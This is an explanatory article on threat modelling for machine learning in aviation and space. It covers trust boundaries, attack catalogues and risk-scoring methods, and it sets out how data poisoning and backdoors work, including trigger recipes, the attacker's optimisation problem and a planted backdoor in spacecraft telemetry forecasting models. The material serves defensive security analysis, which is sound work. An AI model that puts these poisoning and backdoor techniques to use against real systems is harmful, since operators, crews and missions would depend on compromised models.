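# Threat modelling for AI in aviation and space: poisoned data, spoofed sensors, model extraction and compromised updates

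## Where aircraft and spacecraft use AI, and what an attacker can reach

Threat modelling is a computer security method for working out how someone might attack a system before they try. A threat model sets out what the owners want to protect, who might attack it, what those attackers can reach, how they would attack and what would follow. The method has become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) in aviation and space because airlines, aircraft makers, satellite operators and space agencies now use or are testing it for tasks such as predicting engine faults, spotting other aircraft on camera and sorting satellite images.

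Most of these systems rely on machine learning, in which engineers derive a program's behaviour from examples instead of writing out each rule. This gives attackers more targets. Without touching the code, they could alter the training examples (data poisoning), feed a sensor a false signal (sensor spoofing), build a copy of the model from its answers (model extraction) or slip a changed model into an update. A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can supply input to it, alter it or read from it.

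### Training, weights and inference

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. During training, a learning algorithm repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures the error in its answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. For a model that finds aircraft in photographs, each example is an image with a label marking where the aircraft is. Inference is the use of the finished model on new input, without changing the weights. Retraining means running the training process again, usually on more or newer data. It produces new weights, and so in effect a new model, even if the surrounding software is unchanged.

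Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* contrasts this with conventional avionics, where programmers write the logic and then check that the code does what they specified. A trained model has no such written logic to inspect, only a long list of numerical weights, and an engineer who reads them learns very little about what the model will do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) drew the same conclusion for oversight in a paper for a September conference of aviation regulators, writing that one cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and learning process behind it.

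Weber and Franke, two engineers at the space-services company Telespazio Germany, define two more terms in their 2024 workshop paper, *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis*. Production data, as distinct from training data, is the data a model works on once it is in use. In space, production data usually comes from the current mission and training data from an earlier period or spacecraft. Continuous learning means that a system also uses production data to keep adjusting its weights while in operation.

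### One model from collection to retraining

A camera-based traffic detector from Daedalean, a Zürich company founded in 2016, illustrates the whole path. Cameras on a light aircraft feed a neural network (a model built from layers of simple weighted sums), which alerts the pilot to other aircraft nearby. The company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, described most of the steps in an interview for *Inside Daedalean’s push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025). At each step, data or commands cross a trust boundary, which is a point where they pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one.

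Daedalean first collects images by dividing the world into regions and flying an aeroplane and a helicopter across Europe and the United States, over deserts and mountains. The trust boundary lies where the recordings and their labels enter the company's data store, because everyone who uses them after that point treats them as true. Gouverneur said that Daedalean did not yet use data from customers' flights but could consider it. If it did, the trust boundary would extend to every customer's aircraft.

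In training, the boundary separates the data store and any outside software from the computers that produce the weights. Weber and Franke note that developers first choose a base model, which training adapts, and implement the learning algorithm. Tampering with the algorithm can spoil the result even when the data is clean. Daedalean checks its trained model on a separate set of data and then "locks" the model. This check can show that the model has only memorised its examples, but it gives much less protection against an intruder who can write to both the training and test data, or who has hidden a response to a pattern absent from the test images.

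Engineers package a model's weights with configuration settings, preprocessing code that might crop and scale each image, and a version record. Together these files form the model artifact. The boundary at this stage is between the laboratory, where many people experiment, and the release store, where few should have write access. An intruder can ruin a detector without changing its weights, just by altering how the preprocessing code scales images.

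Next, company reviewers, and regulators too if the product is certified, examine documents and test results and approve one particular version. That decision is the boundary, because afterwards other people will install the file without seeking approval again. They need assurance that their file is the one the reviewers approved, which a cryptographic signature on it can provide.

The model then reaches the vehicle through its update channel, the route for new software, data or weights. For an aircraft this is often a maintenance device that a technician connects on the ground, and for a satellite it is a radio link from a ground station. The boundary is the aircraft's loading port or the satellite's command receiver, and its security depends heavily on whether the equipment there checks files before accepting them.

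During flight, an attacker can reach the model through the aircraft's sensors. Daedalean's detector uses camera images, ADS-B (radio broadcasts in which aircraft report their positions) and data from FLARM (a collision-warning device common in gliders). Anyone in the camera's view or within radio range can supply input without breaking into a system. Someone who collects enough of the model's outputs may also be able to copy it.

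Retraining returns to the start, and its boundary is where field data re-enters the training store. Gouverneur said that the company uses further data to improve the algorithm and periodically loads it as an update, and that the aircraft does not learn in flight. A locked model therefore lets people examine new data before it can affect the weights. Continuous learning removes that opportunity for review, and Weber and Franke list as a risk that poisoned production data could destroy a learned model.

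### What is in service and what is on trial

The AI that airlines already use is mostly on the ground. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How AI is already changing commercial aviation* describes models that recommend schedules and routes, search inspection photographs for dents, cracks and lightning damage, and support predictive maintenance. In predictive maintenance, sensors on the aircraft record thousands of measurements, and a model looks for patterns that no single measurement would reveal. For example, a slight rise in engine vibration may mean nothing alone, but it can indicate that a part will soon fail when compared with the history of similar aircraft. Dispatchers, mechanics and inspectors still make the decisions. But the article also notes that operators can replace parts according to their condition instead of strictly at fixed intervals. An operator who does so loses one defence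 against a model that wrongly reports a worn part as healthy.

The cockpit system nearest to approval has been PilotEye, the fixed-wing version of Daedalean's detector, developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne. AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, gives an example of traffic it could help a pilot spot: a glider that carries neither ADS-B nor FLARM and descends silently across the pilot's path. According to the trade magazine Aerospace Testing International, PilotEye can detect a Cessna 172 at 2 miles and a drone of up to 20 pounds at a few hundred yards. Two light aircraft flying head-on at a combined 200 knots would cover those 2 miles in about half a minute.

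Its certification date has moved repeatedly. Warwick, in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification*, reported that certification was expected in early 2025. In June of that year, Aviation International News (AIN, 2025) reported that European and American regulators had completed two of four audits and that certification should follow by the end of 2025. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* then cites Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, as saying that an AI-based traffic detector could be approved early in 2026. In January 2026 the defence and flight-technology company Destinus finished buying Daedalean for $225 million, as Aerospace Testing International reported. It is unclear whether the certificate was ever issued. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 names no approved AI system and describes assistance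 to aircrew as an area where AI is "being explored", which is weak evidence that the certificate had not been issued by then.

EASA did approve a different product in 2026, a system for Embraer's E2 airliner that warns of a runway overrun. Nothing in the announcement indicates that the system learned from data, so it does not count as the first certified machine learning in a cockpit. It could be mistaken for that because Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, had expected the first AI approvals to go to runway overrun warnings, with traffic detection next. AIN's *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (2026) also reports that the system uses "predictive algorithms", but that term covers hand-written formulas for stopping distance as well.

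Other airborne uses are still experimental. Daedalean and the avionics company Moog flew a Bell OH-58 helicopter around a 70-nautical-mile circuit without satellite navigation. The aircraft found its position from terrain features and finished with camera-based landing guidance, which can recognise a runway, a painted "H" or a printed symbol similar to a QR code. AirPro News' *Dassault Aviation Flight-Tests Sovereign AI on Rafale Fighter* (2026) reports flight tests of two cockpit algorithms for a version of the French fighter due in the 2030s. AVweb reports that the finalists in a competition at EASA's AI conference in September 2026 included a cockpit aid that helps crews organise information and compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot.

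Machine learning has flown in space, though less than the research literature might suggest. The European Space Agency's Earth-observation mission FSSCat carried Phi-sat-1, a chip that filters out cloudy images on board so that the satellite does not spend its limited radio time sending them down. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, a 2026 review by Shigol, Peled and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, cites Phi-sat-1 as the demonstration of onboard inference but found that researchers have tested most other applications only in simulations or on test beds. Models that steer a satellite's communication beams have not flown. Models that search telemetry (the stream of temperatures, voltages and other readings a spacecraft sends home) for anomalies are in use but only advise operators, and published results often overstate their performance.

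In mission planning, "AI" often means something other than machine learning. Europe's Mars Express mission uses a planning tool called MEXAR2, which, according to Weber and Franke, uses constraint programming and flow-network modelling. People write down the limits, such as memory and contact times, and the software searches for a plan that satisfies them. A tool like this has no training set to poison and no weights to steal, so an attacker would have to change its code, its constraints or the data it plans from, much as with any other software.

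### How aircraft and spacecraft differ

When an aircraft is on the ground, technicians can open it, test it and swap a suspect part, such as Daedalean's avionics box, which weighs about four kilograms. But manufacturers, airlines, maintenance organisations and suppliers all handle the aircraft, its files or its data during its life, and each handover gives an attacker another point to attack.

Errors are more serious on aircraft because they carry people, but the crew can catch some of them. A pilot who distrusts a traffic alert can look out of the window. This safeguard works best against false alarms, since a missing alert gives the pilot no reason to look. EASA warns that people may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. EASA sorts AI into levels. At Level 0, the system gathers and analyses information with no link to any decision.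 Level 1 is assistance, Level 2 is action under human oversight, and Level 3 is advanced automation. An alerting system like PilotEye fits Level 1. EASA is also preparing for operations without a crew's check, and in June 2026 EASA (2026) published draft guidance that extends to Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent.

Operators cannot physically reach most spacecraft after launch. A satellite in low orbit passes over a given ground station for only minutes at a time, so operators must fit commands, telemetry and any new model into short contacts. Size, weight and power limits keep onboard computers small, which, as Shigol and colleagues note, pushes analysis to the ground. Operators therefore depend on the ground segment, which consists of the stations, control centres, networks and cloud services that run the spacecraft. Attackers often reach this segment first, and they can do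 so from an ordinary network without radio equipment.

Distance also makes mistakes harder to notice. When a cloud filter deletes an image in orbit, the operators never see it. If the filter began rejecting clear images of one region, they would notice only a shortage of images from there, which bad weather could also explain. They could discover the fault if the satellite also sent down a sample of the rejected images.

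### Integrity, availability and confidentiality

Security engineers sort harm by the property an attack destroys. One such property is integrity, which means that data, models and outputs are correct and nobody has altered them without permission. A traffic detector that has stopped reporting drones while its display looks normal has lost integrity, and so has a cloud filter that throws away clear images.

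Availability means that a system or its data is there when someone needs it. An aircraft detector that shuts down in flight is no longer available, but the pilot knows to look outside. In space, the loss can last far longer. Weber and Franke note that if old mission data needed for training were deleted, a team might have to wait for another mission to replace it.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read something. A rival who queries an airline's maintenance model might infer how the airline runs its fleet, or copy the model itself, which took years of engine records to build. A satellite operator might need to protect the historic mission data used to train an image classifier, because an attacker could recover parts of that data from the classifier's outputs.

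### A random fault or an attack

Many of these losses can happen without an attacker. Cosmic radiation can flip a bit in a satellite's memory, which is called a single-event upset; Shigol and colleagues cite incidents on the Galaxy 15 satellite and the Hubble telescope. If the flipped bit belongs to a model's weights, the model's answers may change. An attacker with access to the hardware can cause the same kind of error with a laser or a brief disturbance in the supply voltage, a technique called fault injection.

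Engineers deal with random faults by estimating how often they occur and adding spare equipment. Suppose each of two independent detectors fails once in 10,000 flight hours. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million. If both detectors run the same tampered model, those probabilities can no longer be multiplied, because a single trigger defeats both. An attacker can also choose the worst moment and repeat the attack on every aircraft with the same software.

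Tests against natural wear are weak evidence that a system can withstand deliberate interference. Gouverneur told Scerri that each of Daedalean's cameras still works well with dust or dead insects on part of the lens. Dust and insects land at random, but an attacker can try thousands of patterns on a copy of the model and use the one that works.

Radiation and tampering can both corrupt a model's weights, and the operator may see the same symptom from either, such as a detector that misses an obvious aircraft. Restarting the computer can help tell them apart because it reloads the weights from storage. This corrects a bit that radiation flipped in working memory, but the fault returns if someone has altered the stored file.

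## How a threat model is built, and what published risk assessments found

Engineers build a threat model in much the same order for any system. They list what needs protection, diagram how data moves, mark the trust boundaries, and identify the attackers and what each can reach. Then they list possible attacks, judge how feasible and harmful each one is, assign controls (measures that prevent, detect or limit an attack), and record the remaining risk.

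### The steps applied to an engine-maintenance model

Suppose an airline sends engine readings to a supplier after every flight. The supplier's model estimates wear and selects engines for the airline's mechanics to inspect. The mechanics record what they find, and the supplier uses those findings as labels when it retrains the model.

The team building the threat model starts with the assets, which here include the engine records, the model's weights and the recommendations on the mechanics' screens. A leak of engine records might cost the airline money, but a wrong recommendation could leave a worn part in an engine, so the team ranks the integrity of the recommendations first.

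Next, the team draws a data flow diagram, with a box for each place that stores or processes data and an arrow for each movement between them. One chain of arrows runs from the engine sensors through the airline's server to the supplier's model and on to the mechanics. Another runs from the mechanics' findings back to the supplier's training data. If the team left out the second chain, it would miss that mechanics could poison the training data through their findings. The team then marks each arrow that crosses a trust boundary, such as the one that carries the findings into the training data.

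The team records each attacker's motive and access separately. A mechanic can enter false findings but cannot see the model's weights, while an engineer at the supplier can read and change both. A rival airline that buys the same service can only submit its own readings and study the answers. At each boundary, the team asks what each attacker could alter, block or read. For example, a bribed mechanic could report healthy parts whenever a certain vibration pattern appeared, until the model learned to ignore that pattern.

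The team can rarely look up a failure rate for a deliberate attack, so it asks how many findings the mechanic would have to falsify, what skill that would take and who might notice. The consequence depends on the airline's other procedures. If the airline still inspects engines at fixed intervals, someone will probably find the worn part, though later than they should.

Controls have to fit the attacker. A password on the findings database does not stop a mechanic who knows it, but requiring a second mechanic's signature might. Two mechanics could still collude, so the team records collusion as a remaining risk and names the manager who accepted it. Shigol and colleagues recommend repeating an assessment every year and after any retraining or major software change.

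In this example, the bribed mechanic is the threat, meaning someone or something that could cause harm. The vulnerability, the weakness that lets him succeed, is that the supplier trains on findings nobody has checked. The hazard is a worn part still in service. Safety engineers use "hazard" for any condition that can lead to an accident, whatever its cause, and a broken sensor could produce this one without an attacker. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The airline cannot stop outsiders from offering bribes, but it can lower the risk by fixing the vulnerability or adding an inspection that catches the hazard.

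### Catalogues of known attacks

Teams can draw much of their attack list from public catalogues. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, which sorts what intruders do in computer networks into tactics (goals, such as gaining first access) and techniques (ways to reach those goals). ESA's *Space Attacks and Countermeasures Engineering Shield (SPACE-SHIELD)* applies the same structure to space, with 14 tactics. The Aerospace Corporation, also an American non-profit, introduced SPARTA in 2022, which applies it to spacecraft in particular. MITRE's ATLAS covers attacks on AI.

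In 2024, Weber and Franke found large gaps in how catalogues of attack techniques cover AI. ATT&CK and SPACE-SHIELD had no AI-specific techniques. SPARTA had two entries on poisoned training data and one on sensor spoofing.

Some of this has changed. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques added in ATT&CK's October release, though in the part that covers ordinary business networks. It is unclear whether ESA has added any to SPACE-SHIELD. ESA funded a separate catalogue of security risks for AI in space, which the *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025) summarises. The full catalogue is open only to registered users from ESA's member states.

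The Aerospace Corporation's SPARTA originally described only one form of poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples containing a trigger. The current entry, *Modify On-Board Values* (2022, revised March 2026), adds false labels, skewed sampling and corrupted calibration data. It also describes how operators might send a poisoned model to the spacecraft as a routine update. But the entry lists the same eight countermeasures as before, and only one of them, on the integrity of training data, is specific to machine learning. The others are general measures such as backups, segmentation and onboard intrusion detection.

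According to The Aerospace Corporation's *SPARTA User Guide*, the catalogue includes both theoretical techniques and some that researchers have demonstrated in laboratories or on orbit, so a listing is not evidence that anyone has carried out the attack. The corporation gives nearly every technique a notional risk score from 1 to 25, taken from a grid of likelihood against impact. Scores up to 10 are low, 11 to 19 medium and 20 or more high.

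Poisoned training data scores 14 for a highly critical system and 9 for less critical ones. The Aerospace Corporation's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022) gives higher scores for poisoning a model that watches for intruders, at 18, 15 and 11 for high, medium and low criticality. An attacker who succeeds at this can also hide other attacks. The corporation offers these figures as a starting point for teams to adjust to their own systems.

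Via Satellite's *DHS Promotes Latest Space Cybersecurity Research in SPARTA* (2026) reports that SPARTA has also gained a set of "indicators of behavior" from April 2025 and a list of prioritised countermeasures from March 2026, both publicised by the US Department of Homeland Security. An indicator of behaviour is a pattern that suggests an attack, such as a command that arrives outside its expected time window. The ten groups of indicators cover unauthorised updates, false sensor data and tampering with stored data, but none is devoted to models or their training. A poisoned model that operators had approved and uploaded themselves would probably not trigger the indicators for unauthorised updates.

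ATLAS is more specific about AI. According to MITRE's *Poison Training Data*, an attacker can introduce poisoned data through a supplier of data or models, or after breaking into the system. MITRE also lists poisoned data and altered models as ways for an intruder to keep access after the owner changes passwords or restarts machines. But ATLAS is a general catalogue and does not cover short radio contacts or hardware that nobody can reach. A satellite team therefore needs SPARTA or SPACE-SHIELD to identify routes to the spacecraft, and also ATLAS to identify what an attacker could do to the model.

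### Sixteen risks, sorted by phase

Weber and Franke wrote their 2024 assessment as a first step towards combining those two kinds of knowledge. They considered six categories of AI use: planning, telemetry analysis, processing of logs and reports, assistants that respond to written prompts, search across data sources, and image classification. They then considered which of eight threat sources might carry out each known attack on AI. Shigol and colleagues later sorted attackers into six tiers, which overlap heavily with those sources.

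| Source of threat | Weber and Franke (2024) | Shigol and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored actors | Strategic advantage, with resources for long attacks | Tier 6: covert damage to a rival's capabilities |
| Organised crime | Money, with fewer resources and skills | Tier 5: ransomware, data theft, disruption for hire |
| Insiders | Staff who help outside attackers for money | Tier 4: also staff acting under coercion or from ideology |
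| Terrorists | Ideological aims, few resources | Tier 3: disruption and public distrust |
| Competitors | Strategic advantage | Tier 2: theft of models, poisoning of rivals' data |
| Professional hackers | Reputation or money, with high skill | No separate tier |
| Individuals and activists | Not separate, because their means resemble terrorists' | Tier 1: curiosity, ideology or notoriety |
| Human error | Included | Not an actor |
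| Environmental factors | Included | Not an actor |

Weber and Franke include human error and the environment in their analysis, so it covers accidents as well as attacks. This is useful because some controls work against both. For example, a backup in a second location protects training data from a fire and from an employee who deletes it on purpose.

Their list contains 16 risks, two from development, six from training and eight from operation.

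| Phase | Risks | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Tampering with the base model or its parameters; leaks of mission data used for testing | Security review of reused code and base models; a record of where each component came from; less sensitive test data |
| Training | Biased or poisoned mission data; false material in outside text collections; missing, deleted or badly formatted data | Restricted access; file fingerprints stored separately from the data; backups; two independent text providers |
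| Operation | Spoofed sensors; adversarial examples; malicious instructions in prompts; poisoned production data; extraction of training data or the model | Plausibility checks; comparison between ground stations; limits on queries; supervised retraining; human review |

Compromised insiders are a likely source for 11 of the 16 risks, more than any other group. Professional hackers come next with eight and state-sponsored actors with seven. These counts don't measure how often each group attacks. Weber and Franke call their analysis preliminary and give no scores for likelihood or severity.

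Their tables list at least one control for every risk but do not show how much risk remains after the controls are applied. One control for poisoning is to store a hash of the training data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and to check it before training. This reveals tampering with stored data, but not data that was already false when someone computed the hash. A mission team would have to assess such gaps itself.

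### Putting numbers on the risks

Shigol and colleagues tried to rank the risks with FRAME, a scoring method that Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (*FRAME*, 2025) designed for people who know their own system well but are not experts in attacks on machine learning.

The system's owner picks one attacker and fills in a questionnaire. The owner's answer about each condition an attack needs, such as the ability to alter training data, becomes a number from 0 to 1. FRAME multiplies the numbers for each attack, so an attack that needs two conditions scoring 0.5 and 0.8 has a raw feasibility of 0.4. FRAME then takes the logarithm of each raw feasibility and rescales the results so that the least feasible attack on the list gets 0 and the most feasible gets 1.

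Likelihood is this rescaled feasibility multiplied by a success rate from published research. FRAME calculates it separately for digital attacks, such as altering a file, and physical ones, such as placing a printed pattern in front of a camera. It combines the two as follows:

L = 1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)

If an attack has a digital likelihood of 0.6 and a physical likelihood of 0.2, the combined likelihood L is 1 − (0.4 × 0.8), or 0.68. The final score is L multiplied by an impact score and by 10, with a maximum of 10. If the impact score is 1, the attack scores 6.8.

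For satellites, Shigol and colleagues added attacks from the space literature and three sets of weights for how easily an attacker can reach the model:

| Setting | Weights |
|---|---|
| Segment | User equipment 1.0; ground systems 0.7; payload (the instruments and mission equipment) 0.4; bus (the systems that keep the satellite running) 0.1 |
| Orbit | Low 1.0; medium 0.8; geostationary 0.7 |
| Owner | Private or research 0.8; commercial 0.5; government 0.2 |

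They applied the method to five systems from published studies. One chooses radio frequencies to avoid jamming in low orbit, one shapes the beams of a geostationary satellite, and one allocates beams and frequencies. The other two look for anomalies, one in radio traffic at a network operations centre and the other in a satellite's telemetry.

Poisoning and evasion (the use of adversarial examples against a working model) were among the top five attacks for all five systems. The most common single attack was a form of targeted poisoning in which the attacker cannot see inside the model but can query it repeatedly and observe its decisions. It appeared in four of the five lists, with an average score of 8.42. The equivalent evasion attack appeared in two, with an average of 7.99.

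### How far to trust the scores

Shigol and colleagues call the weights heuristic and say that future work should calibrate them with expert surveys. They give no formula showing where the weights enter the calculation, so the effect of the weights is hard to trace. The beam-shaping system has fairly low weights, 0.4 for the payload and 0.7 for geostationary orbit, yet it has the highest score in both of the paper's heat maps. The paper puts the frequency-allocation system in the payload in its text but on the ground in its heat maps, and the ground weight is nearly twice as high.

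They argue in defence that the ranking stayed stable when they changed the weights. They describe two scenarios, one lowering the geostationary weight to 0.4 to widen the gap between orbits and the other raising it to 0.9 to narrow the gap. The scores shifted, but attacks on integrity such as poisoning still ranked highest.

That support is weaker than it sounds, because both scenarios vary only the orbit. Orbit weights range from 0.7 to 1.0, while segment weights differ tenfold and owner weights fourfold. Each satellite also has only one orbit, so if the orbit weight scales all of a satellite's scores by the same factor, changing it cannot reorder the attacks on that satellite. A better test would vary the weights that differ most and the questionnaire answers about each attack.

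The averages also leave out low scores because they cover only each system's top five attacks. The 8.42 for poisoning omits the one system where poisoning was not in the top five. If it had scored 6 there, its average over all five systems would have been about 7.9. The evasion average would probably fall too, since it covers only two systems. The difference between 8.42 and 7.99 is therefore little reason to defend against poisoning first.

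A larger problem is that Shigol and colleagues' abstract does not match their scores. The abstract calls anti-jamming control and telemetry-based fault detection "especially vulnerable", yet these two systems have the lowest scores in the heat map of security objectives. Anti-jamming scores between 6.45 and 6.97 and fault detection between 6.26 and 7.23, while the other three systems score between 8.34 and 9.03. The second heat map, which groups scores by type of attack, has the same pattern. The paper does not explain the difference.

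This may be impossible to settle with FRAME, because its rescaling step makes systems hard to compare. The most feasible attack on a system gets a feasibility of 1 even if it is very difficult in absolute terms. A well-defended satellite and a badly defended one could therefore end up with similar scores. FRAME is better suited to ranking the attacks on one system.

Even those rankings depend on what researchers have chosen to publish. Shapira and colleagues found that over 80% of the records in the original dataset concerned attacks on integrity and only 4% concerned attacks on availability. Computer vision accounted for 56% of the publications, whereas the five satellite systems mostly handle radio signals and telemetry. When FRAME finds no close match for an attack, it uses less similar ones, so its estimates for availability attacks are likely to be rougher. A language model extracted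 the records from the papers, and a manual check of 50 gave an average accuracy of 0.8.

The evidence that FRAME works comes mainly from expert opinion. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six real systems, including one that schedules satellite beams, and three specialists rated its overall accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. But the specialists had already seen FRAME's rankings, which may have influenced their ratings. A more convincing test would have had them rank the attacks first, then compared their lists with FRAME's.

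FRAME can also understate the risk that remains after a control. To score the effect of adversarial training (adding correctly labelled attack examples to the training data), Shapira and colleagues multiply the original score by the attack's success rate after that training. In their example of a model that ranks shoppers' reviews, this lowers the top score from 5.984 to 1.795. But the original score already includes a success rate, so the formula would halve the score of an attack that worked half the time both before and after the training, even though the defence had achieved nothing.

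The findings still support the more modest conclusion that satellite teams should take poisoning seriously in most uses of machine learning. Weber and Franke reached the same conclusion without scores, finding that poisoned mission data threatened all six of their categories. The two papers draw on much of the same research, so they are not fully independent. SPARTA's score of 14 out of 25 for a highly critical system puts poisoning at medium risk, which is less alarming than the score of 8.42 out of 10.

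### Who would poison the data

The two papers differ on who is likely to poison the data. Weber and Franke consider compromised insiders the most likely source of poisoned mission data. They accept that an outsider could break in and alter the data, but think an attacker would find it easier to recruit someone who already has access. Shigol and colleagues associate poisoning with commercial competitors who want to make a rival's system perform worse.

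Part of the disagreement arises because Weber and Franke describe attackers by their access and Shigol and colleagues describe them by motive. Weber and Franke define a compromised insider as someone who works with outside attackers for money, so a competitor who bribes an engineer fits both accounts. They also include competitors among those who might tamper with a base model before a space company acquires it. Shigol and colleagues also mention covert data poisoning by states and interference with retraining by insiders.

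Neither paper supports its choice with recorded cases of poisoned satellite data, so both choices are informed guesses. Weber and Franke's choice is more useful for selecting controls, because a control has to block a particular kind of access. A team that considered only competitors might check its suppliers carefully and still let any employee change the training data.

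## Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means altering or adding training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model or its software, because the developers train the model themselves on data they believe is sound, then test, approve and install it.

### Poisoning, bias, labelling errors and drift

Training data can be wrong even when no one has tampered with it. Suppose a company trains a model to find ships in satellite images. If most of the images show European harbours in daylight, the model may miss fishing boats off West Africa. This is bias, which means the data does not represent the conditions in which people will use the model. An annotator who marks an oil platform as a ship makes a labelling error. Drift occurs when the world or the sensor changes after training, for example because the camera ages or shipyards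 launch a new type of vessel.

In poisoning, someone chooses the errors in the training data to serve a purpose. A hundred chosen labels among 100,000 can all train the model to follow the same false rule, whereas a hundred careless mistakes have little combined effect because they follow no common pattern.

Bias and poisoning can be hard to tell apart. Weber and Franke point out that data providers may have an incentive to boost the performance figures in the data they supply. Such a provider distorts the data on purpose but without intending to harm the model, and Weber and Franke class the result as bias.

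Poisoning is also hard to tell from drift using the data alone. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*, studied models that forecast spacecraft telemetry. They note that apparent poisoning may come from drift, an unfamiliar sequence of commands or a particular manoeuvre. If a new bump recurs in a battery's temperature readings, the cause could be an attacker or a revised heater schedule, and an engineer who knows the spacecraft has to decide which.

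### What poisoning can do to a model

The crudest poisoning attacks aim to make a model worse in general. An attacker who swaps enough "ship" and "no ship" labels will make a ship detector unreliable everywhere. Developers will usually notice because the model also does badly on their test images, so the main harm is delay and cost.

A targeted attack changes the model's answer only on inputs the attacker has picked in advance. The detector might report one harbour as empty and work normally elsewhere. Tests would reveal this only if they included that harbour.

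A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. To plant one, the attacker might add to the training data a few hundred images of ships with a yellow square on the deck, all labelled "no ship". Training can reduce the model's error on those images by linking yellow squares to "no ship". Anyone could then hide a ship from the model by painting a yellow square on its deck, even if that ship was not in the training data.

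Clean-label poisoning is harder for a reviewer to spot than ships labelled as empty sea, because every label is correct. In one version, the attacker takes images of empty sea and changes their pixels, too slightly for a person to notice, so that a neural network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of one chosen ship image. Training on the altered images, with their correct label of "no ship", then tends to push the network towards classifying the chosen ship image as "no ship" too. This takes more skill than swapping labels, because the attacker needs a copy of the network, or a similar one, to work out the changes.

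A model that forecasts telemetry learns from recordings, with earlier readings as the input and later readings as the correct answer. An attacker who alters a recording changes both the input and the answer, and forecasting models have no human labels to check.

### The attacker's problem in symbols

Researchers often write poisoning as an optimisation problem with two levels, one inside the other:

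Choose P to maximise A(θ*), where θ* is the value of θ that minimises L(θ; C ∪ P)

C is the clean training data, P is the set of poisoned records, and C ∪ P is the two combined. θ stands for the model's weights and L for its error on the training data. The inner level is ordinary training, in which the developers look for the weights θ* that give the lowest error. At the outer level, the attacker scores the trained model with A and looks for poisoned records that raise that score. P can usually contain only a limited number of records.

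The three aims differ only in how they define A. For general damage, A is the model's error on ordinary inputs. For a targeted attack, A is the probability that the model gives the attacker's answer on the chosen input. For a backdoor, A is the success rate on inputs with the trigger, minus a penalty for any change in the model's behaviour on inputs without it, so that the backdoor stays hidden during tests.

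Finding the exact best set of poisoned records is rarely practical, because the attacker would have to train a new model to score each candidate set. Attackers can approximate the answer on a smaller model, or skip the optimisation and use a simple recipe, such as pasting the same trigger into many records. Both main experiments described below used simple recipes, so a skilled attacker could probably achieve more with the same number of records.

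### Where false data can enter

Many people and systems handle telemetry before it becomes training data. Kotowski and colleagues list three ways to corrupt it: feeding in false signals at the source, altering data as it moves between two systems, and changing files on a server. An archive may hold a decade or more of readings, and few people will remember what the older ones should look like.

Flight records have similar weak points, since an airline may pass them to a supplier and mechanics may add findings. Surveillance records are also vulnerable because ADS-B broadcasts carry no proof of who sent them. Someone with a transmitter can broadcast signals for an aircraft that does not exist, and if a receiver archives them, the false record can remain in training data long after the transmission ends.

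Attackers could poison open collections of satellite images at several points. The original images may come from a space agency, but developers often download a repackaged copy, which an attacker could change. Some projects take their labels from public maps that volunteers edit, and an attacker could change those too. People can also alter the scene itself, for example by laying a coloured sheet on land they own before a satellite passes.

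Companies often pay contractors to label data or write examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attackers could infiltrate these contractors, though researchers have studied how hard this is in practice less than how hard it is to alter public web pages.

Web pages matter most for operations assistants, which answer written questions about procedures or faults, because these assistants run on large language models (LLMs) that learn from huge collections of text. Weber and Franke add that language systems tend to give great weight to clauses containing words such as "why", "how" or "because". A false explanation of why a valve failed could therefore have more influence than its length suggests.

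The last entry point is operational data that developers feed back into the model. Kotowski and colleagues write that teams must regularly retrain telemetry models or fine-tune them (train the finished model further on a smaller dataset) because the space environment and mission phase keep changing. Each update gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. If the model learns continuously, a false reading can change it before anyone has seen the reading.

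Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, expect onboard training to become standard in the coming decades. They also describe federated learning, in which several satellites train parts of a shared model and exchange the results. One compromised satellite could pass a poisoned part to the others over the links between them.

### Backdoors in real spacecraft telemetry

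Kotowski and colleagues planted backdoors in models trained on real telemetry from an ESA mission. KP Labs, a Polish space company, did the work with Warsaw University of Technology, ESA and the winners of a competition built around the models.

They averaged 14 years of readings from three telemetry channels into ten-minute steps, which gave 736,417 time points. They then trained a clean forecasting model on this data, using N-HiTS, a model type that ESA's operations centre is considering for operational use. The model reads 400 time points, or about 2.8 days, and predicts the next 400.

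Next they fine-tuned copies of the clean model on poisoned readings. Each trigger was a pattern 75 time points long, such as a sine wave or a square pulse, which they added to the readings once every 400 points. When the pattern appeared in the readings given to the model, it normally appeared again in the readings the model had to predict. The model learned to forecast that the pattern would return. If X is a stretch of normal readings, T the trigger, f_c the clean model and f_p the poisoned one, the result was:

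f_p(X) ≈ f_c(X)

f_p(X + T) ≈ f_c(X) + T

The two models give almost the same forecast unless the trigger is present, in which case the poisoned model adds a copy of the trigger to its forecast. An attacker who knew how a certain event looks in telemetry could use this to make the model predict the event over and over. Kotowski and colleagues write that, in the worst case, the spacecraft could repeatedly enter safe mode, a protective state in which it stops most activities and waits for its operators.

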